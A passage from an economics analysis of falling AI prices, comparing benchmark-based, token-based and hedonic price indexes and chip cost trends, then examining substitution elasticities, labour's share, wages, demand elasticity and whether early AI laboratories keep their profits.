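Epoch AI avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero by fixing a level of performance. It takes a model's score on a benchmark, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and measures how quickly the price falls. The rates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 fell about 40-fold a year on a set of PhD-level science questions. On MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, it fell about 16-fold a year, according to the trend in Epoch's table, even though both series start with the same model at the same price.

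The fastest rate appears to rest on four models released within seven months. In May 2024, matching GPT-4o on the science questions cost $7.50 per million tokens. By December, a small model called Phi 4 could do it for $0.12, a 62-fold fall. Extending the fitted trend to a full year gives a fall of roughly 900-fold, which nobody has observed in that series. Phi 4 may also be a poor replacement for GPT-4o in work that the science questions don't test.

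Starting each price series with the first model to reach a given performance level also makes prices appear to fall faster. That model has no competition yet, so its price may include a large margin, and the first drop partly reflects rivals catching up.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also hold the benchmark score fixed but count all the tokens a model uses to reach it. Their largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on the science questions. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among models that offered the best value at the time, and almost half as fast among all models. They say their rates are lower than Epoch's because newer models use more tokens and because their study leaves out the industry's first years and covers many more models.

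The estimated price decline varies with the level of performance. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest. The cost of running the newest, most capable models on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per question. A firm that needs the best available model may therefore pay more even as the price of last year's capability falls.

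Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses a third approach, a hedonic index, which covers the whole market, including models that aren't the cheapest at their capability level. It estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, then how prices have changed for equally capable models. Adding 100 to every capability score would not change the result, so it doesn't matter that the scale's zero is arbitrary.

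Suppose a company releases a model that is one standard deviation more capable than its current one, at the same price. (A standard deviation here measures the typical spread in capability between models.) As with processors, an index that follows each existing model records no change. But in Zhu's main estimate, a model that much better normally costs about 75 per cent more, so the hedonic index records a 43 per cent fall in price.

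From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price of models fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval: 10 to 59 per cent), while the prices of existing models fell by only 7 per cent a year. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from companies selling better models at similar prices.

The hedonic index has a weakness of its own, because it depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. Zhu found signs that companies may have trained models on the questions in six of the ten benchmarks that hold the scale together. Leaving those six out hardly changes the ranking of the models. Yet under the simplest of Zhu's three statistical methods, the price decline drops from 59 to 32 per cent a year. (The method behind the main estimate gives a smaller drop, from 40 to 29 per cent.)

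Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't establish whether it had risen or fallen, because the number of tokens each model needs per task was measured only once, in summer 2026, and had to be applied to all earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a result for tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch, whose estimate Zhu cites, find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Their estimate follows the cheapest way to reach each level, and Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models involved, so the two results don't conflict.

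The next table converts these estimates, and an OECD estimate that Zhu also cites, into the price after one year of something that initially costs 100.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Period | Price after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, existing models | The model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 93 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, unadjusted | Nothing | March 2023 to March 2026 | 76 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted | Score, used as a ratio | March 2023 to March 2026 | 62 |
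| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Capability, valued at market prices | January 2025 to July 2026 | 60 |
| OECD | Model characteristics | March 2023 to January 2025 | 42 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, counting tokens used | April 2024 to November 2025 | 10 to 20 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Performance, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 8 |
| Epoch | Benchmark score, price per token | Up to early 2025 | 0.1 to 11 |

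The estimates in the middle of the table suit national accounts, which need an average over everything on sale. The estimates at the bottom are a better guide to how cheaply the upstream sector can produce a given capability, but they apply only to buyers who are content with that capability and can switch to whichever model is cheapest. Actual buyers are probably somewhere in between. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell by 86 per cent a year when every listing counted equally, and by 95 per cent when heavily used models counted for more.

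### Chips

The price of computing hardware has fallen more slowly than the price of a fixed level of AI capability. Epoch AI calculates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on new AI chips rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 per cent interval: 36 to 66 per cent). The price of a unit of performance therefore fell by about a third each year.

Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Over a longer period, the speed-up disappears. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began receiving in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, again about 49 per cent a year.

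These figures use theoretical peak performance, which may understate recent progress in running AI agents, because agents also need fast memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing. Each unit of raw computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the price of raw computing had stayed the same, the hardware cost of running agents would have fallen by more than 40 per cent.

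Epoch's chip series isn't suited to tracking shortages. It covers purchase prices rather than rents, ends in 2025, and gives almost every chip a single price for its whole time on sale. If a shortage raised the price of a chip already on sale, the series would not record the increase.

### Productivity, margins and scarcity

None of these price series measures upstream productivity directly. In growth rates,

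price of AI = price of inputs + markup − upstream productivity

where the markup is the price divided by the cost of production. A price can fall from $100 to $62.50 because the producer gets 60 per cent more out of the same inputs. It can fall just as far because the inputs become 37.5 per cent cheaper, or because competition forces the producer to charge 1.25 times its costs instead of twice. An investor who pays 37.5 per cent of the cost to win customers has the same effect, until the money runs out. Only the first of these is a gain in the producer's own productivity. (Cheaper chips are a gain for the upstream sector as a whole if they come from better chip-making, but not if Nvidia has accepted a lower margin.)

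DeepSeek's R1 model illustrates how hard this is to sort out. The Chinese company released R1 in January 2025 at an average price of $1.37 per million tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $37.50. Bontadini and colleagues exclude R1 from their trend because they regard its price as a deliberate strategy for entering the market. Zhu includes R1, which accounts for about a third of the large fall in February 2025. Excluding R1 hides a productivity gain if DeepSeek was mainly more efficient, but including it exaggerates the gain if DeepSeek was mainly choosing to charge less.

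Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes of falling prices by comparing types of model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that sell access to the same one compete closely, and their margins should be thin. Suppose the price of a given benchmark score falls 6-fold a year for proprietary models and 4.5-fold for open-weight ones, while chips become 1.5 times as cost-effective. Competition then explains a factor of 6 ÷ 4.5 = 1.33, hardware 1.5, and better algorithms the remaining 3. Gundlach and colleagues' actual estimate for algorithms is also close to 3-fold a year.

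The method is sensible, but the remainder includes more than algorithmic progress. Keeping servers busier makes tokens cheaper even if the algorithm stays the same. Developers of open-weight models can train them on the output of proprietary ones, so part of their progress is copied from other developers. The hardware trend may also include changes in Nvidia's profit margin. Because Gundlach and colleagues estimate one average rate for the whole period, their decomposition can't show whether algorithmic progress sped up.

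A shortage of AI chips can keep their price from falling even when productivity gains make them cheaper to produce. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of that year, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

Suppose better software doubles the number of tasks a server can do, while the number of servers is fixed and customers want twice as many tasks at the current price. The price of a task then stays the same, but each server brings in twice as much revenue, so its owner can charge twice the rent. The whole gain goes to the owners of the scarce chips, and an economist who looked only at the price of AI services would conclude that productivity hadn't changed.

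A component shortage instead raises prices by raising production costs. If memory makes up 30 per cent of the cost of an AI processor and its price doubles, the processor costs 30 per cent more to make. With the usual pace of improvement and an unchanged margin, the price per unit of performance would fall by 13 per cent that year rather than 33. Judging productivity growth therefore requires chip rents and memory prices as well as token prices. If token prices stop falling while rents climb, productivity may still be rising quickly.

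### Has the decline sped up?

Feedback should make the quality-adjusted price fall faster from 2025, when laboratories began to use AI agents heavily. The speed-up should be larger than growth in their research budgets would produce, and should come from lower costs rather than lower profit margins. In the minimal model, the long-run rate of decline is proportional to the growth of outside inputs. If laboratories went from tripling those inputs each year to quadrupling them, prices would eventually fall about a quarter faster in logarithmic terms, even if the feedback did not change.

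No published series shows that AI has made the price of AI capital fall faster. Chip prices come closest, since performance per dollar improved faster after mid-2024. But customers were already buying Blackwell chips in late 2024, so Nvidia must have designed them before AI agents were in wide use. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI capability fell fastest in the last year of its data, but those data end in early 2025, which is also too early to show an effect from agents. Epoch AI doubts that such rapid falls will persist.

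Zhu's data, which are the best timed, show that the quality-adjusted price fell by 56 per cent between January and December 2025 but did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Anthropic's own index of automation shows AI taking over research work especially quickly in those months. If the feedback was already strong, it had not shown up in list prices by July.

However, a pause of seven months doesn't show that the feedback is weak. The interval for that period runs from a 17 per cent fall to a 32 per cent rise. The decline also comes in steps, and two months account for half of it. Scarce chips may have kept prices up. There is also a delay, because a laboratory that uses agents to develop a model in the spring may not sell it until the autumn.

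Only a very large acceleration would show up in price data this noisy. Suppose a second period of the same length gives an equally precise, independent estimate. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change, the decline would have to speed up from 40 to about 73 per cent a year. In the earlier calculation, a twofold gain in staff productivity made algorithmic progress about 30 per cent faster after two years. If the price index fully reflected that faster progress, its annual decline would go from 40 to 48 per cent, a change well within the margin of error.

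A better test would keep the hardware fixed. Somebody could buy a server, run the best open-weight model that fits on it each quarter, and count how many tasks of a given difficulty it completes per hour. Margins and shortages would not affect this count, so it would rise only as the models and the software that runs them improved. The test would miss progress in chips and in proprietary models, and developers might start to optimise for its tasks. Still, if the count grew faster each year while research budgets grew at a steady rate, that would be much better evidence of feedback than any current price index.

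## Who receives the income as AI capital gets cheaper?

When the price of AI capital falls, firms use more of it, so their total spending on it may rise or fall. If the price halves, the owners of AI capital receive more income if firms use three times as much, but less if firms use only 1.2 times as much. The elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, σ, determines whether the owners' income rises or falls.

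Let r be the yearly rent on a unit of AI capital and w the wage. A firm that minimises its costs uses AI and labour in the ratio

AI capital ÷ labour = constant × (w/r)^σ

Multiplying both sides by r/w turns quantities into incomes:

AI income ÷ labour income = constant × (w/r)^(σ−1)

The logarithm of the income ratio therefore changes by (σ − 1) times the growth of wages relative to rents. Suppose AI capital initially receives 5 per cent as much income as labour. Suppose also that the logarithm of rents falls by 0.487 a year, which is the trend in the capability-adjusted price index, and the logarithm of wages rises by 0.03 a year. After five years, wages have risen about 13-fold relative to rents. The last column shows what happens if feedback makes rents fall 50 per cent faster.

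| σ | AI capital per worker after five years (start = 1) | AI income as a share of labour income (start = 5%) | The same, with the faster fall in rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 13 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 48 | 18% | 33% |

Feedback speeds up the movement in either direction, but σ determines the direction. σ also determines whether past investment raises or lowers the income ratio. In the earlier example, a one-year halt in research left AI capital 25 per cent more expensive, which would make the income ratio 11 per cent lower if σ is 1.5 and 12 per cent higher if σ is 0.5. Whether this difference later fades or widens depends on the loop gain, as it does for the price. Past investment affects the division of income unless σ is exactly one.

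### Substitution before AI

Bontadini and colleagues estimate elasticities of substitution from nine industries in eleven European countries and the United States. They average the data within two periods, 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, and relate changes in each input's share of costs to changes in prices. They leave out the information industry, where substitution may work differently, along with mining, utilities and construction. When they consider only two inputs at a time, they estimate an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labour, 0.82 between ICT capital and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs.

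The calculation is harder with several inputs, because a firm that buys cheaper computers may also change its spending on buildings or training. Bontadini and colleagues use the Morishima elasticity, M, which measures how the ratio of two inputs responds to the price of one of them while the firm readjusts everything else. For labour and ICT,

change in log (labour's share ÷ ICT's share) = (M − 1) × change in log ICT price

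Their preliminary estimate of M is 0.59, so a 10 per cent fall in the price of ICT raises labour's share relative to ICT's by about 4 per cent. Every other pair of inputs also has an elasticity below one. (In one sentence about their simulations, they write the opposite, that an input gains share when it gets cheaper and M is below one. Their formula is right, and their simulated results agree with it.)

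The simulations project income shares over 40 years. If prices keep changing as they did in 2011–2019, when ICT became only 0.6 per cent cheaper each year, labour's share falls slightly. If ICT instead gets 10 per cent cheaper each year, ICT's share reaches zero within 30 years and labour's share rises. Labour's share rises even more if ICT gets 20 per cent cheaper each year and other intangible capital, such as organisational capital, gets 10 per cent cheaper.

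The direction of these results follows from the elasticities, but ICT's share of costs falls to zero largely because of the form of the equations. The published elasticities imply that this share started at about 4 per cent. Each year's price fall lowers it by a fixed number of percentage points, so it eventually reaches zero. Once the share is below about 1.6 per cent, the equations imply that firms buy less ICT as it gets cheaper, which makes little sense. With a constant elasticity of 0.59, the same price decline would leave ICT with about 1 per cent of costs after 30 years. Labour would still gain, but ICT's small initial share limits the gain from its decline.

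Data from before AI may also be a poor guide to AI. Firms' responses to a price decline of 0.6 per cent a year are weak evidence of how they would respond to one of 40 per cent. Firms need years to reorganise around a new technology, so they may eventually substitute more than they do at first. Badly measured prices also distort the estimates. If official statistics capture only half of each price change, a true elasticity of 0.8 is estimated as 0.6, because the same change in shares is attributed to a smaller change in prices.

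The constant in the share equation rises when firms hand more tasks to AI, as in the models of automated research. With σ at 0.5 and the price changes in the opening example, the ratio of AI's tasks to human tasks would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year to keep AI income at 5 per cent of labour income. Faster growth would raise AI's share despite the low elasticity. Bontadini and colleagues accept that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might reduce labour's share.

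### AI capital that the accounts miss

Another measurement problem is that labour's share of a firm's income appears to rise when the firm switches from its own servers to an AI subscription, even if nobody's pay changes. Suppose a law firm has $100 million of revenue, of which $70 million goes on wages, $6 million on AI subscriptions and $24 million to the owners of its other capital. If the firm owned its AI capital, statisticians would count the $6 million as capital income, and labour's share would be 70 per cent. Because it subscribes, they treat the $6 million like an electricity bill and exclude it from the firm's value added. Labour's share is then 70 ÷ 94, or 74 per cent, and AI's share is zero.

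The $6 million appears instead in the accounts of the cloud company or AI laboratory. The two errors roughly cancel across the economy, but they make AI income look more concentrated in the upstream sector than AI use is. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the errors no longer cancel if providers charge well above cost.

Misclassification can even put an estimate of σ on the wrong side of one. Suppose a firm spends $5 on its own computing for every $100 of wages. When the price of computing halves, the firm spends $3 on its own computing and $3 on cloud services for every $100 of wages. Its total computing spending has risen by 20 per cent, which implies a σ of 1.26. An economist who sees only the firm's own computing finds a 40 per cent fall in spending and calculates a σ of 0.26.

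Under the 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts, statisticians will count some long leases of dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the user, and software licences of a year or more as the user's asset. But the revision doesn't cover pay-per-use access, which is how most firms get their AI.

Software's share of American business income has risen sharply since 2017, even without counting subscriptions. Bontadini and colleagues find that much of the rise was in the industries that produce software, and that the share rose only modestly elsewhere. Adding cloud payments back raises the downstream share noticeably, but their data don't separate AI from ordinary storage and computing.

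The rising share doesn't contradict their low elasticities. The estimates exclude the information industry, and firms may have been giving software new tasks. Some of the additional income could also be profit above cost rather than rent on capital. A rising share alone therefore can't show that σ is above one.

### Cheaper machines and labour's share

The best-known evidence for a higher elasticity is Karabarbounis and Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), which finds that labour's share has fallen since the early 1980s in most countries and industries, and attributes about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods. By the share equation, cheaper capital lowers labour's share only if σ is above one. A later NBER summary, *Trends in Factor Shares*, adds that most of the decline happened within industries, so it did not come mainly from capital-intensive industries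 growing faster than the rest.

Glover and Short (2019) reach the opposite conclusion, partly with Karabarbounis and Neiman's own data. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor near or below one, in which case the growing use of capital can't explain the decline in labor's share of income. Their method covers the transition to long-run equilibrium, when the required return on capital can change, so rents needn't move in step with the price of investment goods.

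*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) also finds values below one: 0.92 for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and 0.72 for eleven other countries combined, though the second figure is imprecise. At 0.92, AI income in the opening example would fall only from 5 to 4.1 per cent of labour income in five years.

All these studies cover capital in general, including buildings and vehicles, so none of them measures how easily AI replaces people. On balance, the evidence favours a σ below one for past technology, but it is a much weaker basis for a forecast because AI is spreading to tasks that earlier software couldn't do.

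Even a large AI share of income needn't make the owners of AI capital rich. In the earlier rental example, a unit of AI capital costing $100 earned $85.70 a year, but $78.70 of this covered ageing and obsolescence, leaving a $7 return on the owner's money. If AI income reached 18 per cent of labour income, the owners' return would be only about 1.5 per cent of labour income, and the rest would go on replacing equipment and models. In a separate paper, Karabarbounis and Neiman show that the choice between shares before and after depreciation can matter a great deal for judging inequality, and the two measures differ greatly for capital that loses value this quickly.

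### Income shares and wage levels

Wages can rise even if labour's share of income falls. Caselli and Manning (2019) find in *Robot Arithmetic* that, under plausible assumptions, new technology raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. The working-paper version (Caselli and Manning, 2017) adds the condition that technology must not weaken competition.

The reason is that cheaper capital lowers the cost of making things. If competition prevents firms from keeping the saving and the return on capital goes back to normal, workers receive it, either as higher pay or through lower prices. Leaving out other kinds of capital and technical progress,

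growth of real wages = (AI income ÷ labour income) × rate at which rents fall

In the opening example, this is 5 per cent of 0.487, or about 2.4 per cent a year. If σ is 0.5, the ratio shrinks and wage growth slows towards zero. Even if AI became free, wages would be only about 10 per cent higher. If σ is 1.5 and the ratio has reached 18 per cent, wages are growing by about 9 per cent a year. Workers as a group therefore gain more when σ is 1.5, even though their share of income falls.

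This result requires enough capital to bring the return on capital back to normal. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens when automation moves faster than saving. In the model, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, which rises over time, and a machine and a person are equally good at those tasks. The next table gives an example from the model with σ at 0.5 and four machines per worker.

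| Share of tasks that machines can do | 0% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Wage | 1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Labour's share | 100% | 96% | 80% | 64% | 42% | 20% |

Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Then so few tasks remain that people crowd into them, and wages fall even though output is still growing. From 80 per cent onwards, a person earns no more than a machine.

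More machines can reverse the fall in wages. With 16 machines per worker instead of four, the wage at 80 per cent automation is 6.3 rather than 1. But if machines can do everything, the wage is 1 no matter how many there are, because people no longer do any work that more machines would make more valuable.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the path of wages depends heavily on the timing of automation. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise at about their historical pace. If machines can do everything within five or twenty years, output grows much faster but wages collapse. If a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on the many difficult tasks that remain, wages collapse and then recover as the stock of machines catches up. Automating research as well raises both wages and the return on capital, while a shortage of a fixed input, such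 as minerals, worsens the outlook for wages.

Feedback in the upstream sector could help or hurt workers. It makes machines cheaper, so firms can accumulate them faster, but it may also increase the number of tasks that machines can do. The price of AI capital measures only the first effect.

Autor and Kausik are more optimistic about wages. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in labour's share raises American wages by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of wage growth from 1954 to 2019. Their result assumes competition. If labour's share falls because companies gain market power, they would expect wages to fall too.

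There is a more basic problem with these estimates, which is that they depend on the units of capital. In the simplest case, with σ equal to one,

output per hour = A × (capital per hour)^(1 − labour's share)

Suppose there is $180 of capital for every hour of work. Lowering labour's share from 60 to 59 per cent then raises output by 5.3 per cent and wages by 3.6 per cent. Now count the same capital as 0.18 thousand dollars. The formula gives a 3.3 per cent fall in wages instead. The effect of automation can't depend on whether an economist counts in dollars or thousands of dollars. To avoid this, one would need evidence on how productive machines are at the tasks they take over. (The authors' estimates of σ come from the same equation, so they have the same weakness.)

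Some workers' wages also differ greatly from the average. In Jackson and Kanik's model, wages fall for people whose work AI can replace, for as long as AI is displacing them. Wages rise in line with GDP for doctors, teachers and others whose work neither competes with AI nor helps to build it, and they rise even more for people who are essential for building AI. The ratio between the highest and lowest of these wages depends on AI productivity, not on the number of workers of each type. If the essential builders account for half the cost of making AI, doubling AI productivity quadruples the ratio.

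*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) also predicts that wages rise as AI improves, unless the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is well above standard estimates. This result is reassuring only if those estimates, which come from older technology, also apply to AI.

### Nordhaus's tests

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, is above one, cheaper information technology can make the whole economy accelerate even if the pace of innovation stays the same. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks whether the data show signs of this. Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more effective each year, and σ is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth speeds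 up because the fast-improving input makes up a growing share of the economy.

Capital's share of income may rise only slowly. The ratio of capital income to labour income grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With σ at 1.25, the multiplier is 0.2. If effective capital per worker grows by 15 per cent a year, the income ratio grows by only 3 per cent a year, and capital's share rises from 35 to 42 per cent in a decade. Many other things could cause a change of that size.

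Nordhaus tested several predictions about what should happen if a singularity is approaching. Productivity growth should be speeding up, but according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should be rising towards 100 per cent and, according to Futurism, the prices of capital goods should be falling faster and faster. Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of six predictions, while Futurism counts two of seven indicators as pointing towards a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

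The tests used data from before today's AI, so they can't rule out a change since then. Capital's share of income is also ambiguous evidence. Labour's share of American income fell from 68 per cent in 1987 to 58 per cent in 2019. The theory predicts a fall, but market power, globalisation and weaker unions could also have caused it.

Nordhaus's singularity requires high substitutability in the economy as a whole, whereas self-sustaining acceleration in the upstream sector requires a loop gain above one in research. With a high loop gain and a downstream σ of 0.5, AI capital could rapidly become almost free while its share of income shrank towards zero. The price of AI capital could therefore fall faster and faster even if the economy fails Nordhaus's tests.

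### Revenue as a source of research money

However, the upstream sector has to pay for research, and much of its money comes from customers. In the opening example, if σ is 0.5, total spending on AI falls to a third of its initial level after five years, and if σ is 1.5, it rises to more than four times that level. If AI producers spend a constant fraction of their revenue on research, their research budgets change by the same factor.

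Let ε be the price elasticity of demand for AI, the percentage increase in its use when its price falls by 1 per cent. As AI gets cheaper, customers' total spending on it rises if ε is above one and falls if ε is below one. Unlike σ, ε also includes the effects of growth in output and new uses for AI. Cheaper AI raises output only slightly while AI is a small part of costs, since halving the price of an input that makes up 5 per cent of a firm's costs lowers its total costs by only about 2.5 per cent. If σ is below one, demand will be elastic mainly because firms find new uses for AI.

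In the minimal model, a 1 per cent improvement in upstream productivity changes the research budget by ε − 1 per cent if spending on both people and AI follows revenue. The loop gain becomes

loop gain with revenue = η × (s + ε − 1)

The table uses the earlier values s = 1/3 and η = 1.5, which give a loop gain of 0.5 when the budget is fixed.

| Demand elasticity, ε | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
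| Change in research budget when AI gets 1% cheaper | −0.5% | −0.2% | 0 | +0.1% | +0.5% |
| Loop gain with revenue | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.25 |

When ε is 0.5, lost revenue outweighs the benefit of cheaper AI for research, so each improvement slows the next. When ε is above 1.33, revenue raises the loop gain above one.

The best available estimate is close to the middle of the table. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) use data from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models, and report preliminary short-run elasticities just above one. They therefore see little scope for the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total use of a resource because people find many more uses for it. An elasticity of 1.1 would raise the loop gain in the example from 0.5 to 0.65, strengthening the feedback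 only moderately.

Demand for computing may respond more to lower prices in the long run. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that firms respond to cheaper AI by redesigning their agents to reason for longer, remember more and use more tools, so total demand for computing rises more than the price falls. Their evidence is a theoretical model and simulations of it, which show that the effect is possible but not how large it is.

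Recent growth in AI spending is weaker evidence of elastic demand than it appears, because most of it probably has causes other than falling prices. Yango cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 per cent. These figures imply that prices fell by almost 90 per cent a year. If cheaper AI alone had caused all the growth in output, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.4. With an elasticity of 1.1, however, the price decline would raise spending by only about 24 per cent a year. New uses, growing awareness and investors' money could account for the rest.

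Investors can also fund research when revenue is too low to cover it, so inelastic demand wouldn't cut off funding immediately. But they invest because they expect revenue later, and would presumably stop if customers kept spending less.

When AI gets cheaper, customers sometimes buy better models instead of spending less. According to a seminar summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the average price that users paid stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell, evidently because many buyers moved to better models. These upgrades support producers' revenue as long as better models keep coming, which gives producers a reason to spend on research.

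A successful model release can leave the sector's total revenue unchanged. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) finds that some new models mainly attract new users, while others mainly take business from competing models. Revenue from the second kind may fund one laboratory's research at the expense of another's.

### Do early investors keep their profits?

A laboratory that invests early may have better models and cheaper research for years. Whether it earns lasting profits from them depends on how quickly others can catch up.

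In a rough calculation with the minimal model, a loop gain above one makes a lead self-reinforcing only if imitation is very slow. Suppose one laboratory is a year ahead of another, and both have the same budget from now on. The lead behaves like the price gap after a halt in research. It shrinks on its own if the loop gain is 0.5, and at first widens by about 3 per cent of its size each year if the loop gain is 1.2. In the second case, a follower that closed more than 3 per cent of the gap each year by copying would still catch up, at least until the pace of progress had increased a lot.

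Imitation in AI appears to be fast. Demirer and colleagues find frequent turnover among the leading models, and the number of companies selling access to models has grown quickly. They also report that open-source models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. In the later journal version, they estimate that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold, so buyers have received a large part of the gains.

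Yet most buyers haven't switched to the cheapest models. Nagle and Yue (2025) find that closed models still handle about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, at an average price six times that of open models. These two figures imply that closed models receive about 96 per cent of the spending. (OpenRouter accounts for just under 1 per cent of the market, and its customers may be unusually willing to try different models.)

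Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, or customers may have more trust in the companies that sell them. Fradkin finds that many applications use several models at once, which suggests that the models have different strengths and that their suppliers can keep some pricing power. Demirer and colleagues, however, who interpret the use of several models as experimentation, find that most firms mainly use one. If a firm settles on one supplier, that supplier may be able to charge it more later, when switching has become inconvenient.

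A producer can charge a high price for a model and still make little profit, because it has to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model brings in $100 million in its first year, and competition from newer models then reduces its revenue by 38.5 per cent a year. Its lifetime revenue would be about $260 million. If its revenue fell by only 10 per cent a year, the total would be $1 billion. Stronger feedback lets a laboratory build its next model sooner, but it also leaves less time to recover the cost of the current one.

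Zhang and Zhang include both this erosion and an opposing force. A better model attracts more users, whose feedback provides data to improve it further. If the laboratory learns from the data faster than the data go out of date, a small lead can grow until one company dominates. The frequent turnover among leading models suggests that this hasn't happened so far, although a small group of companies could be taking turns at the top.

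Owners of things that rivals can't copy quickly may keep their profits for longer. Korinek and Suh expect computing capacity to earn very high returns while it is scarce, then the same return as other capital once enough has been built, though they say this may take a long time. Until then, as in the earlier example with a fixed number of servers, the gain from a laboratory's advance may go mostly to the owners of the chips.

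The timing of these profits also affects whether taxing them could compensate workers who lose out. In Jackson and Kanik's model with a single AI producer, the producer's profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI displaces. A tax on profits alone can't yet cover those losses, so the government also has to tax the workers whose wages AI has raised. Later, profits grow large enough to fund the compensation alone. If imitation removed the profits before then, the gains would go to customers and better-placed workers, and the government would have to raise the money from them.
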